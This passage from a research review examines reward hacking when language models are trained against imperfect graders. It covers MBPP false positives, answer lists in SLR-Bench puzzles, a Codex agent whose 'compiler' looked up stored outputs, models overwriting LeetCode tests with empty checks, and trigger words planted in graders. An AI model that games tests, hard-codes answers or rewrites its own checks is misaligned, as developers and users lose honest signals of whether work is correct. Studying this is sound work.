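With the Qwen model, training on the original tests produced 8.37 points more reward than training on the extra tests. Almost all of the difference came from programs that passed the original tests but would have failed the extra ones. The study counts all such programs as false positives, although some were correct.

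| Share of all rollouts in the Qwen runs | Trained with original tests | Trained with extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Earned reward | 58.8% | 50.4% |
| Passed the original tests and the extra tests | 50.0% | – |
| Passed the original tests only | 8.8% | – |

The study gives two figures for the overall share of false positives, 8.82% and about 15%. It describes 8.82% as a share of rewarded rollouts, but that figure matches the counts only as a share of all rollouts. The five runs produced 32,000 rollouts, of which 2,821 were false positives. About 18,800 rollouts earned reward, and 15% of those were false positives.

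A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce false positives. The researcher had each untrained model write 16 programs per task and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4. A task has no leakiness score if no program passes its original tests.

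For Qwen, 77 of the 250 training tasks had some measured leakiness. On these tasks, false positives made up 45.9% of rewarded rollouts during training, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of false positives in training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in exactly the same order. Controlling for the difficulty of the tasks barely changed it. The other two models gave similar results:

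| | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Difference in false-positive share between leaky and other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Audited false positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

Leakiness scores also correlated between models, at 0.69 to 0.75, so much of the problem comes from the tests and from errors that the models share. With Qwen, 18 tasks accounted for about half of all false positives, and 13 tasks were among the 20 worst in all five runs.

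A task with a leakiness of zero can still have flawed tests. Training later produced false positives on 74 such tasks. For tasks with a leakiness of zero, the check had a median of only 14 passing programs to examine, too few to reveal errors the model rarely makes.

### Not every false positive was wrong

The extra tests also had faults. One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution that supplied the expected answers had a bug that made it return 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa", so a correct program would fail 48 of the 102 extra tests. Another task's instructions did not say whether an empty expression counts as having balanced brackets, but an extra test required a particular answer. Other tests rejected correct programs for running too slowly.

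The researcher first planned to check a sample of the false positives by hand. Two checks failed because too many of the verdicts depended on faults in the tests or did not hold up. The researcher then classified all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs using written rules for each task. Each revision of the rules lowered the share judged truly wrong, from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs.

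The final figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%, because a few tasks produced so many of the false positives. Averaging over tasks instead of programs gives a share of about 81%. Faulty extra tests therefore affected relatively few tasks but caused a large part of the false positives. The higher share for Llama is less reliable because the researcher examined its programs less thoroughly.

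### Results on new tasks

The researcher tested the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, another set of short programming exercises with extended tests. The researcher graded all models with the extra tests, regardless of which tests had supplied their training rewards. Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained without them. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points at 95% confidence, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points set in the plan.

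However, neither version of training improved the model much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain, so the experiment rules out a large absolute loss but not a sizeable loss relative to the gain. For Llama, the MBPP results were too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than 1.5 points.

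The average could hide damage on particular kinds of task. On the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests Qwen's wrong programs could pass, the Qwen models trained with the extra tests scored 1.60 points higher. But five tasks accounted for 60% of this difference, and with the DeepSeek model the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction. The researcher had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory.

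### Equal credit for right and wrong programs

GRPO cannot distinguish a correct program from a false positive if both earn the same reward. In the following made-up group of eight rollouts, three programs are correct, two are wrong but pass the original tests, and three fail both sets of tests:

| Program | Rollouts | Advantage with original tests | Advantage with extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
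| Correct | 3 | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| Wrong but passes the original tests | 2 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Fails both sets | 3 | −1.29 | −0.77 |

With the original tests, all five passing programs get the same +0.77, so training reinforces the incorrect ones as much as the correct ones. The extra tests fail the false positives, and the model learns to avoid them.

If a group's only passing programs are false positives, all of the positive advantage goes to programs that are wrong or that the extra tests wrongly reject. This happened in 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, and in almost 14% of such groups for each of the other models.

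The leakiest tasks were those where every passing program in the check before training was a false positive. Only 14.9% of their groups with both passing and failing programs contained a program that passed both sets of tests, compared with 98.8% on tasks with a leakiness of zero. The leakiest tasks also supplied plenty of gradient, because 76.8% of their groups with a passing program also had a failing one.

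### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

The model might learn from these rewards to exploit the missing tests, writing more and more of the wrong programs that earn reward. Or the tests might only accept wrong programs that the model already writes, without such programs becoming a larger share of those that pass. For the length of training that the study covers, its evidence favours the second possibility, which it calls selection.

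False positives made up 14.5% of Qwen's rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Before training, they already made up 15.3% of passing programs. In the DeepSeek runs, their share declined slightly. The same tasks produced most of the false positives early and late in training.

The researcher also checked whether the trained models' mistakes were new. On 11 tasks, trained models had repeatedly made a characteristic mistake, such as returning a particular wrong output. The researcher sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept only the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, the characteristic mistake was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. With other ways of averaging the three models, this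 was true of seven or ten tasks.

The largest exception was a task about removing names that begin with a lowercase letter, where the characteristic output rose from 50.0% to 94.5%. According to the audit, that task's false positives came from the extra tests, which enforced a condition missing from the instructions, so this exception is weak evidence that training taught the model a new mistake.

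The wrong programs also stayed varied. On the task with the largest recurring error, all 55 programs judged truly wrong in the audit were different. A model that had settled on a trick would probably repeat the same code more often. A comparison of token probabilities in the DeepSeek and Llama models also did not show that training had strengthened false positives more than correct programs of similar length.

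The high correlation with leakiness fits selection, but on its own it is not evidence against learned exploitation. A model that training had hardly changed would make the same mistakes on the same tasks as before. If training did strengthen exploitation, it would probably do so first on those tasks, because wrong programs already earn reward there.

### Doubling the training length

A model might need more than 400 steps to learn to exploit the tests. The researcher therefore ran a second preregistered experiment with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three new runs of 800 steps for each model and set of tests. Each step again used two tasks, so each task came up 6.4 times on average.

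The main measure was the share of groups with a passing program in which every passing program was a false positive. It hardly changed in either model:

| | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Change per 100 steps, in points | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| 90% interval | −0.33 to +0.31 | −0.77 to +0.75 |
| Smallest rise detectable with 80% probability | 0.43 | 1.0 |

For DeepSeek, this is reasonable evidence against strong growth, though a steady rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps would add up to about 3.4 points by the end. The Llama test was underpowered, with a roughly 63% chance of missing a total rise of about four points. The continuation did not include Qwen, the model the researcher had examined most closely.

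The share of false positives among rewarded programs can stay flat even if training reinforces some wrong programs, as long as correct programs become more common at the same rate. During the longer runs, the proportion of all rollouts that passed both sets of tests rose by about 0.75 percentage points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and 1.26 for Llama. By one estimate, false positives as a proportion of all Llama rollouts also rose, by 0.155 points per 100 steps. Another estimate was consistent with no rise, and most of the increase came early, when the model was also getting better at writing correct programs.

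The continuation used the same 250 tasks as the first experiment, so it tested the effect of more visits to these tasks, but not whether a different set of tasks would give the same result. Most of these programs are only a few lines long. A longer task may offer more ways to pass the tests without solving the task, and the model may need more practice to find them.

### Larger models and longer tasks

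In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a model with nine billion parameters. The model had to fix problems in real software projects by reading files, editing code and running commands, without access to the tests that would grade its changes. The team trained it on 512 tasks for 80 steps of 16 tasks each, so it saw each task 2.5 times on average, and used three random seeds.

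In one version of the training set, the team added 493 tests covering 143 of the tasks. In a sample of changes that had passed the original tests, the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong ones. Training reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower with the new tests. Scores on two benchmarks of new tasks differed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong changes, so the quality of the code could have improved without raising these scores.

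To find out whether training with the new tests had changed the model, Zhang and colleagues applied the tests to code changes written by models trained without them. This lowered the reward almost as much as training with the tests had. In two pairs of runs, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them. Penalizing false positives, the changes that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, had barely made them rarer. In the runs without the new tests, about 19% of passing changes on the 143 tasks would have failed the new tests throughout training.

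The MBPP runs show the same lack of adaptation. Qwen models rewarded for passing the extra tests did so in 50.4% of training rollouts. Models rewarded with the original tests passed both sets, a slightly stricter standard, in 50.0%. Models that see each task so few times seem to learn little about the faults in its tests, whether the reward encourages them to exploit those faults or avoid them. Exploitation may therefore have failed to grow because training was short, not because missing tests are harmless.

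Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found a benefit from stronger tests. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 4,889 software tasks whose original tests would accept a plausible wrong fix. One run used the original tests and another used strengthened ones. On new tasks, the run with strengthened tests scored 59.1% at step 200, while the run with the original tests scored at most 55.5% up to step 350. They did only one run with each set of tests, so chance may account for part of the difference.

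The benefit probably did not depend on repetition. If these runs used 16 tasks per step, as the study's main training run did, 200 steps covered only 3,200 of the 4,889 tasks. Weak tests may still have affected many tasks at once by rewarding a general habit, such as fixing only the example in a problem report. Every task in this pool also had tests that the team had found too weak, which was not true of MBPP.

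Liu and colleagues also permanently removed a task from training once all eight of its rollouts succeeded, whereas the MBPP experiment kept all its tasks throughout. By step 250, the run with the original tests had lost 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% in the other run. Some of the extra tasks removed were probably ones the model had only appeared to solve. The model could no longer practise them, which could have lowered its score on new tasks even if it had never learned to exploit a missing test.

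Better tests have also helped an even larger model, Qwen3-32B. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that generating new tests for the training tasks and selecting a more varied set of tests each raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by about 1.5%. Model size alone is unlikely to explain why some experiments find a benefit and others do not, since they also differ in their tasks, how weak the original tests were and how many of the faults the new tests fixed.

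A more capable model might recognize its wrong programs and submit them anyway. In a side experiment to the MBPP study, two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, read programs without running them and estimated whether each was correct. They could often tell a small model's false positives from its correct programs, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Their AUCs were only 0.62 and 0.64 on false positives they wrote themselves, and they did no better on each other's. Many errors that pass weak tests may therefore be unintentional even in stronger models. But these models were not rewarded for exploiting the tests, so the result does not show what they would learn in training.

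Many more passes could change the outcome for small models too. On the tasks whose tests accept the most wrong programs, nearly every reward goes to a false positive, and further visits would reinforce those programs again. Clipping limits each update, so a rare trick needs far more rewarded visits to become common than the three to six in these runs. A wrong program that the model already writes often would need fewer. Training the same models on the same 250 tasks for 25 or 100 visits each, with both sets of tests, would show whether selection eventually turns into learned exploitation.

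## Programs and rules that list the expected answers

Most of the wrong programs in the MBPP runs seem to have passed the tests by accident. A model can also pass without solving the task by giving the grader the answers it checks for. For example, a program can store the expected output for each test input, and a rule can list each example with its label.

The model can copy these answers from the prompt or from test files it can open, even on its first visit to a task. It can also recall them from its weights, but only after earlier visits have stored them there. A model that learned to write 12.8 for the sail problem was recalling the number, because the prompt did not contain it.

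A model that copies visible answers can produce the same output as one that recalls them from training. If the expected answers in the prompt or the test files were changed, a model that copies would give the new answers, while one that recalls would still give the old ones. Unlike recall, copying also works on held-out tasks whose answers are visible.

### Puzzles about trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports shortcuts on a set of logic puzzles called SLR-Bench, and copying is the simpler explanation for them. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels. Correct rules can take many forms, so the usual grader applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it produces the right labels, rather than comparing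 it with a stored rule.

In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car, which the model writes as `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` The usual grader also accepts `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`, which only repeats the labels in the prompt.

To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but leave colours and other attributes unchanged. They then apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle:

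| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a red car, eastbound | train0 | t1 |
| Train with a blue car, westbound | train1 | t2 |
| Answer: trains with a red car go east | Passes | Passes |
| Answer: train0 goes east, train1 goes west | Passes | Fails, because it does not mention t1 or t2 |

An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on models whose weights are not public. However, it would not detect a model that had memorized the correct rule for a familiar puzzle, because a rule about red cars still works after the renaming.

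Some lists looked like general rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars, such as car0_1 or car10_1. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. But the usual grader also accepts a plain list, so disguising one would earn no extra reward. The model may have written its list as a rule only because the prompt asked for a rule.

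### Shortcuts by model and difficulty

The benchmark has 1,000 test puzzles in four equal tiers of difficulty. The table gives the number of shortcuts for some of the models, with the share of hard puzzles for which the model found a real rule:

| Model and reasoning effort | Basic and easy (500 puzzles) | Medium (250) | Hard (250) | Hard puzzles really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
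| GPT-5 Mini, high | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

GPT-5 Nano produced almost three quarters of the shortcuts in the study. It found a real rule for only 3% of the hard puzzles, but the usual grader would have given it a score of about 77% on them, compared with 50% for GPT-5.

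Shortcuts were much more common on difficult puzzles, as one would expect if training had rewarded lists of answers. A shortcut increases the reward most when honest attempts fail.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight models that they believe had no RLVR training, and conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. They also point out that OLMo-3.1 produced 13 shortcuts after a longer period of reinforcement learning than OLMo-3, which produced none. That comparison does not show whether more training steps or more repetition of the same tasks caused the difference.

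Later results for more models, on the public *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, make the pattern less clear. Thirty of the 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7. All seven combinations with more than 20 shortcuts use OpenAI models. The number of shortcuts does not always rise with reasoning effort. GPT-5 Nano had 70 at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had 4, 57 and 11.

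### Training with two different graders

To test whether the grader causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. The usual grader rewarded one copy, and the renaming test rewarded the other. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both graders, with a maximum score of 10.

In the run with the usual grader, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the usual grader's score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. If a pass earns all 10 points and a failure none, about 35% of rollouts were passing with a list. In the run rewarded by the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. In these runs, reinforcement learning therefore produced the lists only when the grader accepted them, which may be why some reasoning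 models on the leaderboard have no shortcuts.

The study does not report how often each puzzle came up in training, and it did not vary the number of puzzles. A larger pool would probably not have prevented the lists, because every prompt contains its own labels. A model that learns to copy them on one puzzle can do the same on a puzzle it has never seen.

### A compiler that looked up its outputs

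An agent can also copy expected answers without any change to its weights. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with tests that the agent could see and run. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features in more realistic ways. The agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised the code over many steps, while a search program chose which versions to develop further.

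One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form that a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own compiler identified the input program, looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

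Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup table because it ranked versions by their visible score, which could not distinguish the table from a good compiler. Another compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and against a different set of tests, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones.

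The lookup table is a case of copying, since the agent could read the test programs and compute their outputs. The answers were in the program instead of the model's weights, so the agent would have to rebuild the table in a new session. Repetition still contributed, because the search made many attempts against the same tests. In an earlier study of GPU code, included as an appendix by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100.

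Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were reportedly rare across the benchmark. Agents much more often wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. For this reason, one database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

### Hard-coded samples in competition programs

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted hard-coded answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning. They trained models to solve competition programming problems, using about 40,000 synthetic tasks for reinforcement learning. They then inspected 700 rollouts by hand, four for each of 175 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

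Sixty rollouts, or 8.6%, contained a hacking pattern. In 56 of them, the program included sample inputs with their expected outputs. The other four always gave the same output or made a similarly empty guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 programs failed every hidden test. The remaining one also contained a correct general algorithm, so it did not need the samples.

The model most likely copied the samples from the problem statements, where programming competitions usually print them. Wu and colleagues call the samples memorized, but they came from test problems, not training tasks. Training also involved little repetition. The runs made 270 updates with a batch size of 512, so each task came up about 3.5 times on average, even if the batch size counts tasks and not rollouts.

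Training may have rewarded the habit even though it failed on the benchmark. A program earned five points multiplied by the fraction of tests it passed, and lost two points if it did not compile. If one of a task's ten tests is a sample from the problem statement, a program that hard-codes the sample's answer earns 0.5 points. If the other seven rollouts in the group pass nothing and earn 0, GRPO gives the hard-coded program the same advantage it would give a complete solution. A program that always prints the same number can also get a positive advantage if the other rollouts run out of space before producing any code and lose two points.

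This explanation is untested. Wu and colleagues inspected only rollouts generated after reinforcement learning, so the count does not show how much of the behaviour was present beforehand.

Wu and colleagues also describe a failure that looks more like recall. When the model ran short of space on a hard problem, it sometimes stopped reasoning and said it would translate an accepted C++ solution into Python. If the solution was real, it probably came from pretraining and not from seeing the problem repeatedly during reinforcement learning. But the model may have invented it, and elsewhere they describe such translations as hallucinations.

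### Answers without written reasoning

A model can also stop working out its answers without copying or recalling them. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025), one task is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The model may skip numbers but has to keep them in order. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the longest is 335, 452, 606, which occupies rows 3, 4 and 5 and has a length of 3. The prompt asked for the rows and the length, but in one run the reward depended only on the length.

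After a few updates, the Qwen2.5-7B model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave short final answers. The pool held 1,572 problems and each update used 256, so one pass took about six updates. The reasoning therefore began to disappear around the first of the run's 20 passes, too early for the model to have memorized the answers by seeing the problems repeatedly.

Alam and Rastogi tested the trained model on lists whose lengths did not occur in training. They sampled 256 responses per problem and took the most common answer. The model gave the right length for about 58% of problems but the right rows for only about 8%. It had apparently learned to estimate the length from the general look of the list, a heuristic that carries over to new problems. When they rewarded only the exact rows, the model got them right for 42% of problems.

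They also fitted a statistical model to predict the language model's answers from simple features of each list, such as how often one number is larger than the one before. It explained 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the untrained model's. This is weaker evidence of a heuristic, because the features also help to predict the true length. The answers of a model that solved every problem properly would therefore be predictable too.

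A small bonus for keeping a reasoning section kept the responses long but did not restore the reasoning. Nearly every response then contained Python code, but the model never worked through the code to reach its answer. The effect also depends on the task. On a scheduling task, rewarding only the final number improved both the model's choice of activities and its count of them.

### When hard-coding pays

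Hard-coding raises the reward when the model has already seen most of the test inputs used to compute it. The compiler task had 46 visible and 299 hidden tests. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests, and the real compiler passed 53%. If the search had used all 345 tests, the table would have passed about 13% and the real compiler about 44%, so the search would have selected the real compiler.

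Fitting code to visible tests did not seem to help the agent in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Team. An automated review found this behaviour in 30% of training rollouts on software tasks. These rollouts solved 51.6% of their tasks, and the others about 63.6%. The behaviour may not have caused the difference, since the agent may fit its code to the tests more often when a task is hard.

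Hard-coding can also be detected by reading the program's code, as well as running it on extra inputs, because stored answers are usually easy to see. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that lets agents hard-code test cases or edit the test files, an AI judge was very good at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

None of these studies varied how many times a model trained on each task, so they do not show how much repetition a model needs before it can recall the expected answers. Recall should be easiest when the answer is short and never changes, as in the sail problem. It should be much harder with a hidden set of program tests, because the model would have to discover the inputs as well as the outputs. Changing the tests each time a task is repeated would make stored answers useless, but a model that can read the new tests could still copy the answers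 from them.

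## Loopholes that work on every task

Unlike a remembered answer, a grader loophole that works on every task also earns reward on new tasks, so a model can learn it without seeing any task twice. In the experiments below, exploitation became dominant within about the first two passes through the tasks, and in the clearest case no task was repeated.

### Planted faults in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues built graders with known faults and measured how each fault affected training. The tasks were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate these without limit, so each run used 32,000 sums without repeating any, with 64 sums at each of 500 steps and four rollouts per sum.

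Every faulty grader in the table accepted all correct answers. They differed in which wrong answers they also accepted. The figures show true accuracy on new sums after training:

| Wrong answers that the grader accepted | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in a response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
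| Those in a response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by only 3.4 points, while rewarding a single word reduced it almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal working. Almost every response then earned the reward, so training had little left to improve and accuracy stopped rising. When the word was "python", the model switched to writing code-like text, made up an output for the code and gave that as its answer. The reward reinforced this way of responding, and the model lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

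Models could learn to exploit the loophole quickly. When the grader accepted answers close to the true value, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after the model had trained on 3,200 sums once each. Results were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

The team also made the "python" fault unreliable. When the word earned the reward only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed permanently. In the Qwen run, it began to decline but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader.

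Comparing average rewards explains much of this. A wrong answer with the word earns an average reward equal to the chance that the fault works, while an honest attempt earns the model's accuracy. If the fault always works, honest attempts can never earn more. If it works half the time, they earn more once accuracy passes 50%, which these models could reach early. In that case, the outcome depends on whether accuracy passes 50% before the model settles on using the word.

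### Why the trigger has to be within reach

When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote "python" during training. The grader still had the flaw, but training could not reinforce an exploit the model never tried, so the model learned as if the grader were perfect.

The effect of a trigger also depends on what else the model tends to do when it produces it. The team measured this with the conditional advantage:

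conditional advantage = average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger

A rollout's true advantage is the advantage a perfect grader would give it. If one of four rollouts is correct, its true advantage is +1.73 and each wrong rollout's is −0.58. A trigger that appears only in wrong rollouts therefore has a conditional advantage of −0.58. If a trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong rollout, its conditional advantage is the average of their two advantages, about +0.58.

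To test the measure, the team trained OLMo3 7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
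| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of normal working, so they spread along with correct answers, and training levelled off early. The other two phrases tend to appear in worse answers. The rarer one faded before it could do harm, but the more common one spread until the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the tasks.

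A low error rate at the start therefore doesn't guarantee safety. In another test, the team halved the range of near-miss answers that the grader accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value. This grader made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it taught the model to aim too high or too low.

### What the theory of noisy graders leaves out

The best-known theory of imperfect graders predicts the result of training from two error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine them in a measure called Youden's index:

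*J* = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1. A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.6, and one that ignores correctness has a *J* of 0. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a task, GRPO changes it at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. If it is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is negative, wrong answers eventually replace correct ones. As long as *J* stays positive, more noise slows learning but does not change the final result. For a grader that reverses every verdict with probability *p*, *J* is 1 − 2*p*, the same factor as in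 the experiments by Plesner and colleagues.

Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs, using a grader with random errors, and accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of *J*. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, the model scored 20.8 with a perfect grader. At a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected correct answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones. Runs of limited length thus do not reach the endpoint that the theory predicts, and false positives do more harm than the formula predicts.

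The planted "python" fault contradicts the theory more directly. Its grader accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and *J* could not be negative, however many wrong answers it also accepted. In that case the theory predicts no progress at worst, but accuracy fell from about 20% to 0.6%.

One reason is that the theory gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses are correct and ten of the 800 wrong ones contain a trigger. The FPR is 1.25%, and *J* is almost 0.99. If training spreads the trigger to every wrong response, the FPR rises to 100% and *J* falls to 0, even though the grader has not changed. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to drift during training, but their equation does not predict that the model itself will raise them.

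Even an up-to-date value of *J* would not explain the collapse, because the theory assumes that training selects directly between correct and wrong answers. In practice, it selects between ways of responding. The model can work through the sum, which succeeds 20% of the time at first, or write the code-like text, which always earns the reward. Training favours the code-like text, so the model stops working through the sum and its correct answers disappear. *Checking the Checkers* identifies the lack of a theory of errors that a model can learn to trigger as the largest gap in this field.

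### A programming loophole learned in less than two passes

A testbed released in December 2025 uses a flaw that a developer could plausibly introduce by mistake, unlike a planted trigger word. It consists of 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The same flaw in all 992 lets a submitted program replace the tests that are supposed to check it. The prompt names the test function but does not point out the flaw.

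The testbed's developers trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO. Before training, only 0.09% of its responses exploited the flaw or tried to. After about 80 to 100 steps, the model was exploiting it regularly. Each step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each problem, so

problems per step = 256 / 16 = 16

steps per pass = 992 / 16 = 62

Exploitation therefore took hold after 1.3 to 1.6 passes, when the model had trained on each problem only once or twice. By the end of training, at 200 steps or 3.2 passes, it exploited the flaw in about 79% of its responses to problems it had never trained on. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw did neither.

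At the initial rate, the first pass would contain about 14 exploits or attempts among its 15,872 rollouts, nearly all on different problems. All of them were examples of one trick, which the model could use on the next problem even if it had not yet trained on that problem. If each exploit had worked only on its own problem, the model would have had little chance to practise any of them.

A larger pool would probably have delayed this very little. With 10,000 problems, the first 100 steps would have used 1,600 different problems instead of 992 problems and 608 repeats, and the trick would have worked on all of them. But nobody has tested this, and the DeepMind result is a reason for caution, because training on fewer problems sped up exploitation of the AI judge there even though its weaknesses applied across many problems.

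### Exploitation that fails, fades and returns

A model's early attempts to use the loophole may go unrewarded. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with a similar flaw and found three phases. During roughly the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts but received no reward for it, because the new tests still contained real checks that the models' own programs failed. The rewriting then became rarer, and the models tried to solve the problems. From about step 25, the rewriting returned, now with tests that checked nothing, and soon dominated training. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

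With 16 problems per step, the return began after only about 400 visits to problems. If the pool had at least that many problems and training went through all of them before repeating any, the model would not have seen any problem twice by then.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to rewriting the tests because honest solutions earned so little reward. To check this, they first trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They then limited how many of the 256 rollouts per step could contribute to the update as correct solutions, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting the tests.

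They also suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing program needs, which made the later exploit more effective. A simpler possibility is that a few of the early rewrites already checked nothing. Only those would have earned reward, so training would have selected them. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The scarcity of honest reward also explains why the LeetCode exploit took over while "let me verify" faded in the arithmetic experiments. The phrase appeared in 5.9% of responses and was associated with worse answers, while the exploit was far rarer at first and was associated with failed programs. A model could soon solve most of the arithmetic problems, so a rare trick could add little reward. On hard programming problems, honest attempts kept failing, so the exploit remained the easiest way to earn reward.

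Models that learned the exploit were worse at solving problems without it. When Wu and Tang tested the models without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.2% after training without the flaw. On HumanEval's easier exercises, it solved 57.3% instead of 68.2%.

### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Deng and colleagues used the 992-problem testbed to build SimHack, a program that predicts the onset of exploitation before a training run begins. For each problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the model solves the problem, that it exploits the flaw, and that it does neither. A simulation works as follows:

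1. Estimate the three probabilities from the untrained model's attempts at each problem.
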